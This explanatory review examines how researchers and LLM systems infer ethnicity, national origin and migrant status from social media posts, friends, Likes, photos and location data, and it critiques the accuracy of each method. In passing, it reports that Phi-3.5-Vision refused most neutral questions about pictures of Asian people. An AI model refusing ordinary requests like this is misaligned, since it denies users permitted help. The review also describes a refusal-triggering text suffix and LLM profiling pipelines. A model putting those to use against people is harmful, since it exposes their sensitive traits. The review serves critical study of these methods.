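Wood-Doughty and colleagues took a 1% sample of tweets from July 2011 to July 2019 and kept users whose profile description contained one of ten English words, including "black", "caucasian" and "latina". They left out words for a country of origin, such as "Colombian", so the data covers four ethnic groups but not national origin. The search found 2.67 million users. The researchers filtered out colours, plurals and stock phrases, and scored each profile for how likely it was to contain a real self-description. Words that often accompany a self-description, such as "farmer", raised the score more the closer they were to the keyword, so "Black farmer" scores higher than "Black beans farmer".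 On profiles that people had checked by hand, the score was right 72.4% of the time.

The filters left 1.72 million users, and the score cut them to 228,000. By 2019 the researchers could still download only 135,000 of these accounts, which they used as one training set. A second set had 112,000 users whose profiles paired a keyword with a word for a person, as in "Asian guy". About nine in ten users in both sets were White or Black. The two sets together contained only 7,756 Hispanic users, so the third set had 7,756 users from each group, or 31,000 in total.

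The researchers compared these sets with about 2,100 users whom crowd workers had labelled in earlier studies, and also tried combining the two kinds of data. On each they trained three models:

- one that used the user's name, profile details and a single tweet;
- one that counted the words in up to 200 recent tweets;
- one that passed the same tweets through DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that turns text into numbers.

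They tested every model on the survey sample that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar had collected, so they could check each guess against the person's own answer.

The word-counting model trained on crowd workers' labels had the highest overall accuracy, at 83.2%, which is 2.4 points better than labeling every user White. It correctly identified 95.1% of White users but only 0.9% of Hispanic users, or about two out of some 220. The table gives the recall for each group, in percent, for the same type of model trained on different data.

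| Training data | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' labels | 95.1 | 49.8 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 83.2 |
| Balanced self-reports | 41.1 | 77.1 | 16.7 | 51.3 | 43.3 |
| Both together | 81.1 | 68.7 | 20.1 | 30.1 | 74.6 |

A public health researcher who used the most accurate of these models to study Hispanic users would have almost nobody to study.

Part of the problem is that the more unbalanced the training data was, the worse the model did on small groups. Suppose 3% of the users in the training data are Asian, about the same share as among the users crowd workers labelled. Before the model sees any tweets, the odds that a user is Asian are about 1 to 32. If the user's words are eight times as likely to come from an Asian user as from anyone else, the odds rise to 8 to 32, or 20%, and White is probably still the best guess. With four groups of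 equal size, the odds would start at 1 to 3, and the same words would raise them to 8 to 3, or 73%, making Asian the best guess. The researchers gave extra weight to users from rare groups during training, but this doesn't add any new examples to learn from.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. About 11% of the users labeled by crowd workers were Hispanic, several times the Asian share, yet the model found far fewer Hispanic users. Their tweets may be harder to tell from other people's.

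Wood-Doughty and colleagues also ran the test on 452 users, with equal numbers from each group, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best result, 52.6%, came from the DistilBERT model trained on both crowd workers' labels and balanced self-reports. The same model scored 43.7% when trained on the crowd workers' labels alone, so the self-reports helped despite being noisy. The best model recognised about two-thirds of Black users and half of White users, but only a quarter of Hispanic users. Among Hispanic users, the labels White and Asian were each slightly more common than the correct one.

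### A higher score on the same survey

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar report an AUC of up to 0.884, for Black users, on essentially the same survey sample. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 52.6% because an AUC measures how well a classifier ranks a group's members above everyone else, not how many people it labels correctly.

The researchers also trained and tested their models differently. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained on most of the survey users and tested on the rest, repeating this until they had tested everyone. Their training and test users therefore came from the same recruitment drive, whereas Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested on people quite unlike those in their training data. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar also had up to 3,200 tweets per person, compared with 200 for Wood-Doughty and colleagues, and got their best score by combining the tweets with NamePrism, the name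 classifier trained on contact lists.

The two studies are most comparable on accuracy when the four groups are equal in size. By that measure, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar reached 55.5% from tweets alone and 61.7% with names added, while Wood-Doughty and colleagues reached 52.6%. The comparison is still rough because Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar balanced the groups by duplicating users from the small ones, while Wood-Doughty and colleagues left out users from the large ones. On the unbalanced sample, their best accuracy was 84.2%, only 3.4 percentage points better than always predicting "White".

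The AUC scores are more useful for comparing text with names.

| Method | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (NamePrism) | 0.681 | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.719 |
| Tweets | 0.870 | 0.710 | 0.781 | 0.797 |
| Both | 0.884 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.825 |

Tweets help most with Black users, whose surnames are often the same as White users'. For Hispanic users, names alone predicted ethnicity better than all the tweet content. Combining names and tweets improved the score for every group, so each contains information that the other lacks.

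This study also shows how much the source of the labels matters. A word-counting model trained on crowd workers' labels had an AUC of 0.946 for Black users when tested on other crowd-labelled users, but 0.859 when tested on the survey users. For Hispanic users, with a smaller set of crowd-labelled users, the AUC dropped from 0.912 to 0.603. The crowd workers had looked at the same profiles and tweets that the classifier used, so the first test partly measures how well a program can copy an observer's impressions. Some of the drop may instead come from differences between the two sets of users.

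Labels based on location had a similar problem. Another dataset labelled users' ethnicity from the census make-up of the places they tweeted from. Classifiers trained on it averaged an AUC of 0.970 on other data from the same dataset, but only 0.560 to 0.729 on people who had stated their own ethnicity. People who share their location are not typical Twitter users, and they may not be tweeting from home.

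### Reasoning over a whole post history

Suppose Nadia writes that she still hasn't got used to snow after the summers of her childhood. A program that counts words would get little information from that post, because none of its words is typical of any group. An LLM could combine it with posts about her first school and her parents' work to guess that she grew up in the Gulf, without first being trained on labelled users.

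*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well LLMs infer personal attributes from text. The team found that LLMs could do this on a scale nobody had managed before, and that the usual ways of anonymising text did little to prevent it. The attributes included place of birth but not ethnicity. As Tsaprazlis and colleagues explain, the team tested 520 real Reddit profiles and kept the data private because it was sensitive. Much later work has therefore used invented people. In the best-known public dataset, SynthPAI, LLMs playing invented characters wrote more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments.

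*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that also shows which posts led to each guess. An LLM goes through the posts one by one and notes any hint of a personal attribute, such as a mention of a job, a currency or a childhood memory. The system links these notes into a network in which each note points to its post. For each attribute, the LLM then consults the relevant part of the network, makes a guess and cites the notes behind it. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses on SynthPAI for three methods, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

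| Method | Place of birth | Average of eight attributes |
|---|---|---|
| All posts in one prompt | 92.0 | 88.7 |
| AutoProfiler, which works in several steps | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| GraphProfiler | 92.0 | 86.7 |

Place of birth is thus easier to infer than the average attribute, at least for these users. But the scores probably overstate how well the methods work. An LLM wrote the posts, so another LLM only has to recognise how an LLM imitates someone from a given country. The scoring also accepts broader answers, such as the right country when the label names a city. There were also only 700 labels across all eight attributes, an average of fewer than 90 each.

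Khan and colleagues also tested both methods on 208 real Reddit users, but only for age and sex. GraphProfiler was right 84.6% of the time and the single prompt 92.1%. They did not test place of birth on real people, or ethnicity at all.

Nadia was born in Kuwait, so that is the correct answer to the place-of-birth question. If the LLM answered Lebanon because she often posts about Lebanese cooking and her cousins in Beirut, the benchmark would count the answer as wrong, even though Lebanon is her national origin. A good score for place of birth is therefore weak evidence that a system can identify ethnicity, and even weaker evidence that it can identify citizenship.

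*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark that comes closer to what an immigration agency might want to know. Its 28 attributes include hometown and immigration or visa status, though again not ethnicity. The researchers invented the 50 users but modelled their habits on 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote. Each user has ten posts with pictures, in which the researchers planted clues to some of the attributes.

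The main score takes into account how precise a guess is and how much harm it could do:

score = Σ (precision × sensitivity) / Σ sensitivity

Precision runs from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a fully specific one, and sensitivity runs from 1 to 5. Suppose a user's posts contain clues to a hometown with sensitivity 2 and a visa status with sensitivity 5. A program that finds only the exact hometown scores (1 × 2 + 0 × 5) / 7 = 0.29, while one that finds only the exact visa status scores 0.71.

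An LLM that read only the text, in one pass, scored 0.22. Argus, the system built by Peng and colleagues, scored 0.55. It also examines the images, keeps a list of unproven guesses and checks them with web and map searches. The text-only LLM did worst on attributes that require combining several posts, where it scored 0.14 and Argus scored 0.56. The researchers give results only for broad categories. On the category that includes hometown, name, birthday and other basic facts, the text-only LLM scored 0.26 and Argus 0.61. On the category that includes visa status, religion, sexual orientation and politics, they scored 0.18 and 0.52. Readers can't tell from these averages how often either system got a visa status right. The scores also cover only attributes for which the researchers had planted clues, and a real account may contain none.

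When the researchers removed the step that checks evidence, Argus found some correct value for 74% of the planted attributes instead of 71%, but its main score fell to 0.50. It made more guesses, and they were vaguer. Counting only the correct values would have made the version without checks look better.

Some LLMs can also retrieve posts on their own. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 only the Twitter usernames of 1,384 survey participants. The models looked up the accounts and inferred age, gender, social class and politics with moderate to high accuracy. The study did not test ethnicity or national origin.

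The one recent result on ethnicity is much less impressive. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on 10,000 posts by 1,000 people whose race they knew from a survey. From the text alone, the LLMs guessed race with 79% accuracy. They correctly identified nearly all the White authors, but their recall for every other group was close to chance. Wood-Doughty and colleagues' most accurate model showed the same pattern. The 2026 result comes from a single study with only about ten posts per author, and an LLM that read thousands of posts by one person might do better. But there is no good evidence yet that LLMs identify ethnicity from ordinary posts as well as they identify the birthplaces of invented users.

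Cues to ethnicity in a text can affect what an LLM does even when nobody asks it to infer ethnicity. In their main experiment, Pagan and colleagues asked three LLMs to recommend 10 posts out of 100, with no information about who wrote them. Black authors' share of the recommended posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected ones. After the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, this gap remained statistically significant for only one of the three models. A preference for Asian authors remained for all three.

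### Rewriting posts to prevent inference

Users who want to hide where they come from can change what they post, but masking names and other obvious identifiers isn't enough. In an earlier test, GPT-4 still guessed 56% of personal attributes correctly after a Microsoft tool had masked such identifiers.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses LLMs to find and rewrite text that reveals a writer's attributes. One model picks out the words that contribute most to a guess, and another explains step by step how it infers the answer from the text. An LLM then rewrites those passages, and the process repeats. On SynthPAI, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy over eight attributes from 70.6% to 33.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.5% to 34.7%.

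Place of birth was one of the easier attributes to hide. Llama 2, a fairly small model from 2023, guessed it correctly 83.75% of the time from the original text and 15.00% of the time from the rewritten text. Its accuracy on income fell only from 51.25% to 41.25%. Yan and colleagues explain that rewriting works less well when there are few possible answers, since a model can always guess one of them. Sorting ethnicity into four census groups would create the same problem, and on a mostly White platform the guess "White" is usually right anyway. Rewriting would therefore probably hide a birthplace better than an ethnicity, but the study did not test this.

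Rewriting posts to protect the writer loses some of their meaning. Yan and colleagues asked an LLM to judge how well the new text kept the original meaning, how readable it was and whether it contained invented details. The combined score was 86.65 out of 100 when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 80.83 with the older GPT-3.5. A simpler rewriting method scored 88.29 and 91.66 respectively but gave less protection in most of the tests. An LLM's rating may also miss what matters to the writer. Changing "My sister's wedding in Beirut" to "a family wedding abroad" keeps most of the meaning, but Nadia's cousins might wonder why she wrote it that way. Her Arabic posts are harder to disguise because the language itself is the clue, and translating them would exclude some of the people she wrote them for.

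The same team's other defence leaves the post as it is and adds a string of characters at the end that makes an LLM refuse to answer. It cut Llama 2's accuracy at inferring place of birth to zero, and the text stayed about 98% similar to the original. But to find the string, the user needs access to the inner workings of a model like the attacker's. An attacker who noticed the string could also delete it before running the model, so rewriting the post seems more dependable.

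Deleting posts is a cruder defence, and it helps less than one might expect. For the real Reddit users in Khan and colleagues' tests, GraphProfiler typically cited about 3% of a person's posts as evidence for a guess. The researchers took 30 invented users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly and removed the posts it had cited. It still got 66.4% of the guesses right, compared with 80.9% when they removed the same number of posts at random. Place of birth was among the attributes that deletion protected best. For 30 of the real users, 73.3% of the guesses about age and sex were still right after deletion, probably because people with long posting histories repeat themselves.

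These defences don't change the name on the account. Even if Nadia rewrote every post that hints at Kuwait, her surname, Khoury, would still suggest Lebanon.

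## Inference from friends, likes and photos

A program can guess a user's ethnicity from their friends, the pages they have liked or a photo, even if they have replaced their name with a nickname and deleted every post. Friends are the hardest to hide, because each friendship also shows on the other person's account.

### Guessing from friends

Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. Khanam, Srivastava and Mago (2020), in *The Homophily Principle in Social Network Analysis*, define it as like-minded people interacting with one another. *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us* (2010) also lists race and ethnicity, age, religion, education, occupation and sex among the traits that produce it. *ePluribus* (2010), the Facebook study that estimated users' ethnicity from census data on names, found homophily among ethnic groups on the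 site.

A classifier based on friends uses the connections of users who have disclosed their ethnicity to label users who haven't. The simplest version assigns a person the most common ethnicity among friends who have disclosed theirs. *Privacy in Social Media* (2018), a survey of such methods, describes classifiers that learn from public profiles and label people whose profiles are private.

Suppose a program labels users as Arab or not Arab by majority vote among their friends. Nadia has ten friends on the platform, and the program has ethnicity data for eight. Three are cousins who describe themselves as Arab American, and the other five are hospital colleagues who are not Arab, so the program wrongly labels Nadia as not Arab.

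The vote ignores how rare each kind of friend is. Suppose 10% of the platform's users are Arab American, and half of their friends are too. If everyone has about the same number of friends, only one in 18 of other users' friends is Arab American. An Arab American friend is therefore nine times as common among Arab American users as among everyone else, while a friend who isn't Arab is about half as common (9/17). For a randomly chosen user the odds of being Arab American are 1 to 9, so for Nadia they are:

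odds = (1/9) × 9³ × (9/17)⁵ ≈ 3.4

The same eight friends give a 77% probability that she is Arab American. With these numbers, an Arab American user with eight labelled friends would have an Arab majority among them only 36% of the time, so majority voting would miss many members of a small group.

The calculation goes wrong when friends are not separate evidence. Nadia's colleague Tom has no Arab ancestry, but he married into a Lebanese family, and three of his eight labelled friends are in-laws. The program gives him the same 77% because it counts one marriage three times. Some programs also use their own guesses about one person as evidence about that person's friends, so a mistake about Tom can lead to mistakes about his friends.

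The measured results for ethnicity are old. Cesare and colleagues describe a study that predicted Twitter users' race with 78.8% accuracy from the profile descriptions of connected accounts. In their review, studies that used only posts averaged 0.76 for accuracy and 0.51 for F1, while studies that added profile or network data averaged 0.81 and 0.73. The reviewers suggest that segregated networks explain the improvement. Their explanation is plausible, but the averages come from separate studies of different users. Where friends live can also indicate a person's nationality.

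### Facebook Likes in 2013

In the best-known study of this kind, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who averaged 170 Likes each. Likes were public by default at the time. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a user had clicked. They compressed the columns into 100 broad patterns and trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict each trait from those patterns, repeatedly holding back a tenth of the users for testing.

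The researchers labelled the ethnicity of 7,000 randomly chosen volunteers by looking at their profile pictures, so the labels record perceived ethnicity. They classed 73% as Caucasian, 14% as African American and 13% as other.

According to the paper's summary, the model told African Americans and White Americans apart "in 95% of cases". This is an AUC of 0.95, which means that the model, given one random user from each group, would identify which was which 95% of the time. Outside an experiment, users don't come in such pairs. A classifier with this AUC might, for example, correctly label 88% of Black users and mislabel 12% of White users as Black. Among 1,000 people like those in the sample, it would correctly label 123 of the 140 Black users but also label 88 of the 730 White users as Black, for a precision of 58%. That figure excludes the 130 people in neither group, whom a program with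 only two categories would have to mislabel.

The model relied mostly on pages with no obvious link to the trait. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and people who liked Hello Kitty were more likely than others to be African American. Avoiding Lebanese pages might therefore do little to hide Nadia's background.

Later tests of how well Likes predict ethnicity are hard to find. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, applied a similar approach to the income of 2,623 Americans. Predictions from Likes and status updates together had a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual income, accounting for about 18% of the variation. The ethnicity result is based on Facebook as it was more than a decade ago and may not hold for today's platforms.

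### Profile photos and emoji

Face-analysis software is trained on photos that people have labelled. It finds a face in a picture and classifies it, but many profile photos show a pet, a landscape or a whole family. In one study that Cesare and colleagues describe, the commercial service Face++ detected a face for only 49% of 346,050 Twitter users.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared two free programs, DeepFace and FairFace, on 739 photos of real people. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested both programs on AI-generated faces, using the ethnicity in the image generator's prompt as the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of race labels that were correct.

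| Faces | Number of groups | DeepFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5 | 70 | 87 |
| Same photos | 4 | 80 | 90 |
| AI-generated | 4 | 88 | 96 |

The scores on generated faces are probably too high, because an image generator asked for three Black women may draw faces that are easier to classify than real ones. The researchers also left out the Middle Eastern and Latino categories because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confuse them with others. The test therefore doesn't show how the software would label Nadia.

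The accuracy of image-capable LLMs also depends on the list of groups. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the numbers that such models produce for a face, and the best was 95.84% accurate with four groups. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested downloadable models on sorting about 2,000 photos into seven groups of equal size. The best model scored 69%, compared with 14% for random guessing, and all of them did poorly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces. The test's labels also record perceived ethnicity.

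Emoji are a much weaker visual clue. Many emoji of people and hands come in five skin tones as well as the default yellow, so a user who always picks the same tone gives a program a hint about skin colour. But Nadia might choose the same tone as someone from Italy or Korea, and users who keep the default give no hint. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-5 to consider emoji when guessing the ethnicity of X users but did not measure how much emoji helped.

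### Which requests LLMs refuse

Whether an LLM will guess ethnicity from a face depends on the model and sometimes on the face. GPT-4o supplied ethnicity labels when Yang and colleagues gave it profile photos. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models, most of them small, neutral questions about generated pictures of people. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about pictures of Asian people, which the other models answered normally. LLaVA-NeXT, a downloadable model, inferred the cultural background of people who looked Middle Eastern. These patterns largely held with real photos.

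AI models can draw a trait that they refuse to guess. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, found that models from OpenAI and Google consistently refused to say whether a person in a photo was gay. When asked to edit a face to look, for example, "Hispanic" and "gay", Google's model refused about one request in a thousand. OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the set of faces, and sometimes refused a request that it had accepted on another try. A classifier could tell the edited Hispanic and White faces apart 99.8% of the time. Every edit request combined an ethnicity with a sexual orientation. The researchers did not test how often the models would refuse to guess ethnicity.

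The companies' written rules are stricter than their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban classifying individuals by their behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and give inferring sensitive attributes as an example. This wording could cover guesses from names and posts as well as from biometric data. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans biometric systems that categorise people to infer their race, which is similar to the EU ban listed in OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found that the terms of five LLM companies differ widely and create complications for social scientists who use the models. These rules don't affect someone who runs another developer's downloadable model on their own computer.

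### When the signals disagree

A program that uses several signals needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *State-level Racially Motivated Hate Crimes Contrast Public Opinion on the #StopAsianHate*, used a fixed order of priority for 46,058 Twitter users:

1. words in the profile description, such as "Korean" or "Latino";
2. the photo, which DeepFace classified;
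3. the surname, which ethnicolr looked up in census data;
4. the language that the name appeared to be in.

They put self-description first because they thought it was the most accurate, but gave no test results to support the order. The keyword list also included "Algerian" as a sign of being Black, though the census would classify an Algerian American as White.

The surname probably had almost no effect. Lyu and colleagues used the photos to estimate age and gender, so they had already removed everyone whose photo did not show exactly one face. The photo would therefore nearly always have determined the classification of users without a keyword in their profile. Suppose 90% of people with a user's surname are Hispanic and 10% are White, and the software labels the user's photo White. The priority rule classifies the user as White. But if the software labels 40% of Hispanic faces and 90%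 of White faces as White, the odds that the user is Hispanic are 9 × (0.4 / 0.9) = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

The pipeline labelled 1.55% of the users as Hispanic, compared with 17% of American Twitter users in a Pew survey. Some of the gap may reflect who was tweeting, since the tweets were about violence against Asian Americans. A rule that favours the photo over the surname when the two conflict would also produce this kind of gap.

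Yang and colleagues let the LLM weigh the clues itself. They gave it progressively more information about 263 X users.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy on race (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 69 | 0.59 |
| Profile description added | 72 | 0.62 |
| One tweet added | 77 | 0.69 |
| Two more tweets added | 80 | 0.72 |
| Profile photo added | 85 | 0.79 |

With the names, description and photo but no tweets, accuracy was 84%, so the tweets added very little once the model had a photo. The value of the photo is less certain, because its five-point gain amounts to about 13 people and the researchers switched from GPT-5 to GPT-4o for that step. Annotators had also decided each user's ethnicity mainly by looking at selfies, which gives an advantage to any method that uses photos. And because Yang and colleagues excluded profiles with unclear or conflicting clues,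 the test left out many of the cases in which a program most needs a good way to resolve conflicting clues.

### Disclosure by other people

In the example with eight labelled friends, Nadia disclosed nothing, and the 77% estimate came entirely from what her cousins and colleagues had made public. If one cousin removed "Arab American" from her profile, the program would have seven labelled friends and its estimate for Nadia would fall to 27%. Her privacy therefore depends on choices her cousins make, probably without thinking of her. Hinds and Joinson (2018) note in their review of 327 studies, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, that this makes it unclear what informed consent would mean.

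Staying off the platform may not help either. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) describes how a social network could use the contact lists its users share to build "full shadow profiles" of people who never joined. The researchers simulated this with data from the social network Friendster, treating some users as if they had no account and predicting their sexual orientation from other people's contacts. They did not try to predict ethnicity, but the same cousins probably have Nadia's brother in their address books, even if he has never opened an account.

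## Inferring country of origin and migrant status

To label someone a migrant, a program has to infer both the country where they live and the country they come from. If a user named Nadia lives in Detroit, her surname, her posts about childhood and her cousins' profiles are evidence of where she comes from, but they don't show where she lives. Researchers usually infer country of residence from the locations that some users attach to their posts. Country of origin is harder to infer, and an error about either country can make someone who has never moved look like a migrant.

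### Where someone lives

A location tag records where a person was at one moment. *The Residence History Inference Problem* (2020) calls the task of inferring where someone lives from such tags ill-defined, and finds that every earlier study relied on a rule of thumb. One simple rule, from *Geo-located Twitter as proxy for global mobility patterns*, treats users as residents of the country they tweeted from most and as visitors everywhere else.

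Assigning people to the country they tweet from most fails for those who post mostly on holiday. Over a year, someone who tweets once a week at home and five times a day during a two-week trip to Greece will send about 50 tweets from home and 70 from Greece. Counting days with at least one tweet gives 50 for home and 14 for Greece, which is why many later methods count days.

*A general approach to detecting migration events in digital trace data* describes two common errors in methods that infer migration from how often a person appears in each place. They label people who often cross into a neighbouring area as migrants, and they miss migrants who interrupt their stay with a short trip. The study's method instead looks for continuous segments of time in one place. The researchers read the tweets of 100 people it had labelled as migrants and found direct evidence of a move on the inferred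 date for 91 of them. This is good evidence of precision, but it doesn't show how many migrants the method missed.

### Nationality from travel and friends

Jisu Kim, Alina Sîrbu and colleagues developed a method at Pisa that assigns each Twitter user a country of residence and a country of nationality, and classifies the user as a migrant if the two differ. Kim's *Essays on International Migration using Big Data Analytics* (2021) reproduces the original 2020 paper. "Nationality" in this method means the country a person feels they belong to, which could be where they were born or grew up, so it is closer to national origin than to citizenship.

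The first sample started with 34,160 people who had sent location-tagged tweets from Italy between August and October 2015. The researchers added the accounts these people followed, which they call friends, and downloaded up to 200 recent tweets from each user. They then assigned each user's residence for 2018:

1. Count the days on which the user tweeted from each country, and choose the country with the most days.
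2. If most of the days have no known country, choose the runner-up, provided that the user tweeted from it on at least one of those days.
3. If that fails, add up the time between consecutive tweets from the same country and choose the country with the longest total.
4. If there is still too little to go on, leave the user out.

The fourth step applied to 49,276 of the 117,502 active users, or 42%.

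For nationality, the program gives every country C a score for each user:

score(C) = 2 × (share of the user's tweets sent from C) + 1.5 × (average share of friends' tweets sent from C)

The method takes the country with the highest score as the user's nationality. The full formula has two more terms, for the languages that the user and their friends tweet in. The researchers tried different weights and got the best results with both language weights at zero. Kim attributes this to the dominance of English on Twitter, where people write in it to reach a larger audience.

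Suppose Nadia and her friends tweet from three countries.

| Country | Nadia's tweets | Friends' tweets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 40% | 2 × 0.70 + 1.5 × 0.40 = 2.00 |
| Canada | 25% | 35% | 2 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.35 = 1.03 |
| Lebanon | 5% | 25% | 2 × 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.48 |

The formula makes her an American living in America, so it misses her, although she is a migrant by every definition in use.

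The formula will fail to classify most settled migrants as migrants. If a user sends a share r of their tweets from the country where they live, that country scores at least 2r. Any other country can score at most 2(1 − r) + 1.5, and only if all the user's friends always tweet from there. The country of residence therefore scores at least as high as any other once r reaches 87.5%. Someone who moved ten years ago and flies home for two weeks each summer is well above that, so the formula will misclassify them whoever their friends are.

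### How well the labels hold up

Kim checked the program's estimates of residence against 3,065 accounts whose profiles named an identifiable country, and they matched about 86% of the time. Agreement was lower for some countries. Of the accounts the program placed in the United States, only 57% gave the United States as their location, though some of those profiles may have been out of date.

The check on nationality is a weak test, although its average F1 of 0.99 over 12,223 users looks much better. The correct answers came from the language setting of each profile. Where several countries share a language, the researchers chose the one the user had tweeted from most, so tweet locations helped to produce both the guess and the answer. They also chose the weights to fit these same users. Of the users, 10,781 were Italian, so a program that always answered "Italian" would have been right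 88% of the time.

The test also left out everyone whose profile was set to English, since that was the default. Kim kept the profile answer for users in the test and used the formula only for the rest. So the formula applied mainly to people like Nadia, whom the test did not cover.

Kim, Sîrbu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising different communities of Twitter users*, applied the method to a larger sample of 200,354 users. They could assign both countries to 51,888 of them, and the two countries differed for 4,940 of these (9.5%).

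The researchers then compared each destination country's share of the Italian emigrants they had found with its share in official figures, either from AIRE, Italy's register of citizens living abroad, or from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the countries in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The larger sample's results come from *Home and destination attachment* (Kim, Sîrbu and colleagues, 2021).

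| Destinations | Official source | First sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | AIRE | 0.753 | 0.831 |
| Europe | Eurostat | 0.711 | 0.762 |
| Rest of the world | AIRE | 0.626 | 0.56 |

The two official sources correlate at only 0.91 with each other, so 0.831 is a good result. As Kim suggests, errors in the register may partly explain the lower figure outside Europe.

None of these figures shows that the individual labels are right. Suppose Germany has the most Italian emigrants, followed by Switzerland, France and Spain, and Italian tourists prefer the same countries in the same order. A program that labelled only tourists as emigrants would get a perfect rank correlation even though every label was wrong. The comparison also covers only Italians abroad, so it is not evidence about the other nationalities in the sample.

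### People who look like migrants

The residence test suggests how many migrant labels could be wrong. If the program put 14% of people in the wrong country of residence and got every nationality right, it would label about 14% of those who had never moved as migrants. That is more than the 9.5% of all people it labelled as migrants. The real number of false positives must be lower, because both guesses use tweet locations and are often wrong together, in which case the program labels the person a native of the wrong country. But real migrants could be a minority of the 4,940 people it labelled as migrants.

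Four kinds of people are especially likely to be in the wrong group:

- **Tourists.** Someone who turns on location tags only when travelling can end up with a holiday destination as their residence and their real home as their nationality.
- **Students.** The program chooses the country with the most days in the year, so seven months on an exchange is enough. The United Nations definition that Kim cites requires at least a year.
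- **Diaspora families.** A woman born in Germany to Turkish parents might send 60% of her tweets from Germany and 40% from her grandparents' town in Turkey. If 20% of her friends' tweets come from Germany and 80% from Turkey, Turkey wins by 2.0 to 1.5, and she becomes a migrant in the country where she was born.
- **People with foreign friends.** "Friends" include any celebrity or newspaper a user follows. An Irish user who travels a lot and follows mostly British accounts can come out as British.

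The labelled migrants' tweets also raise doubts about the labels. These users tweeted from more countries than the natives did and used #travel much more, along with #sunset and #photography. Kim and colleagues conclude that migrants travel more, which may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the program had mistaken travellers for migrants.

The hashtag data support the same conclusion. The researchers assigned a country to each hashtag that people in one country used far more than others did. On average, 44.7% of a native's hashtags were assigned to their own country. For migrants, only 5.1% were assigned to the country of nationality and 3.4% to the country of residence. Kim and colleagues treat these percentages as measures of attachment to each place. But emigrants who follow the news from home should score higher, and the figures seem more consistent with travel and photography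 accounts.

The researchers say they label individuals only to calculate totals and do not release anyone's migration status. A follow-up, *Where do migrants and natives belong in a community* (Kim, Pratesi and colleagues, 2022), added an analysis of the privacy risk.

### Facebook's count of people who have lived abroad

Researchers have used Facebook's advertising tool to estimate migration without seeing any individual accounts. The tool estimates how many users match an audience description before the advertiser pays for anything, and one available description has been people who used to live in a given country and now live in another. A demographer can therefore get an estimate of how many Facebook users are women aged 30 to 34 who live in Texas and used to live in Mexico, without placing an advert. Emilio Zagheni and colleagues used the tool in 2017 to estimate the number of international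 migrants in the United States, as Martín, Li and Ge (2020) recount in *Towards real-time population estimates*.

The tool classifies people by where they used to live, not by citizenship or country of birth. Nadia could appear as a former resident of Canada or Kuwait, but not of Lebanon, where she has never lived. An American who has come home after five years in Berlin could appear as a former resident of Germany. Facebook has not explained in detail how it decides who belongs in these groups.

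The raw counts are also wrong in ways that differ between groups, since older people and people from some countries use Facebook less. Demographers correct for this by comparing the counts with an official survey, such as the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and estimating a separate adjustment for each country of origin and age group. In a simplified form:

survey estimate = Facebook count × origin adjustment × age adjustment

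Suppose the survey finds 120,000 women from Mexico in some age group and Facebook counts 60,000, so the combined adjustment is 2. If Facebook's count rises to 66,000 the next year, the corrected estimate is 132,000, available long before the next survey. This works only if the adjustment stays the same. If no one had moved but the number of these women on Facebook had grown by 10%, the estimate would still rise by 12,000.

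In 2019, Monica Alexander and colleagues used Facebook data to study how many people left Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. They compared the change in the number of Puerto Ricans with the change in other migrant groups over the same months. A change in Facebook's popularity or its counting rules should affect all the groups, so the difference between the Puerto Rican change and the others is a better measure of the hurricane's effect.

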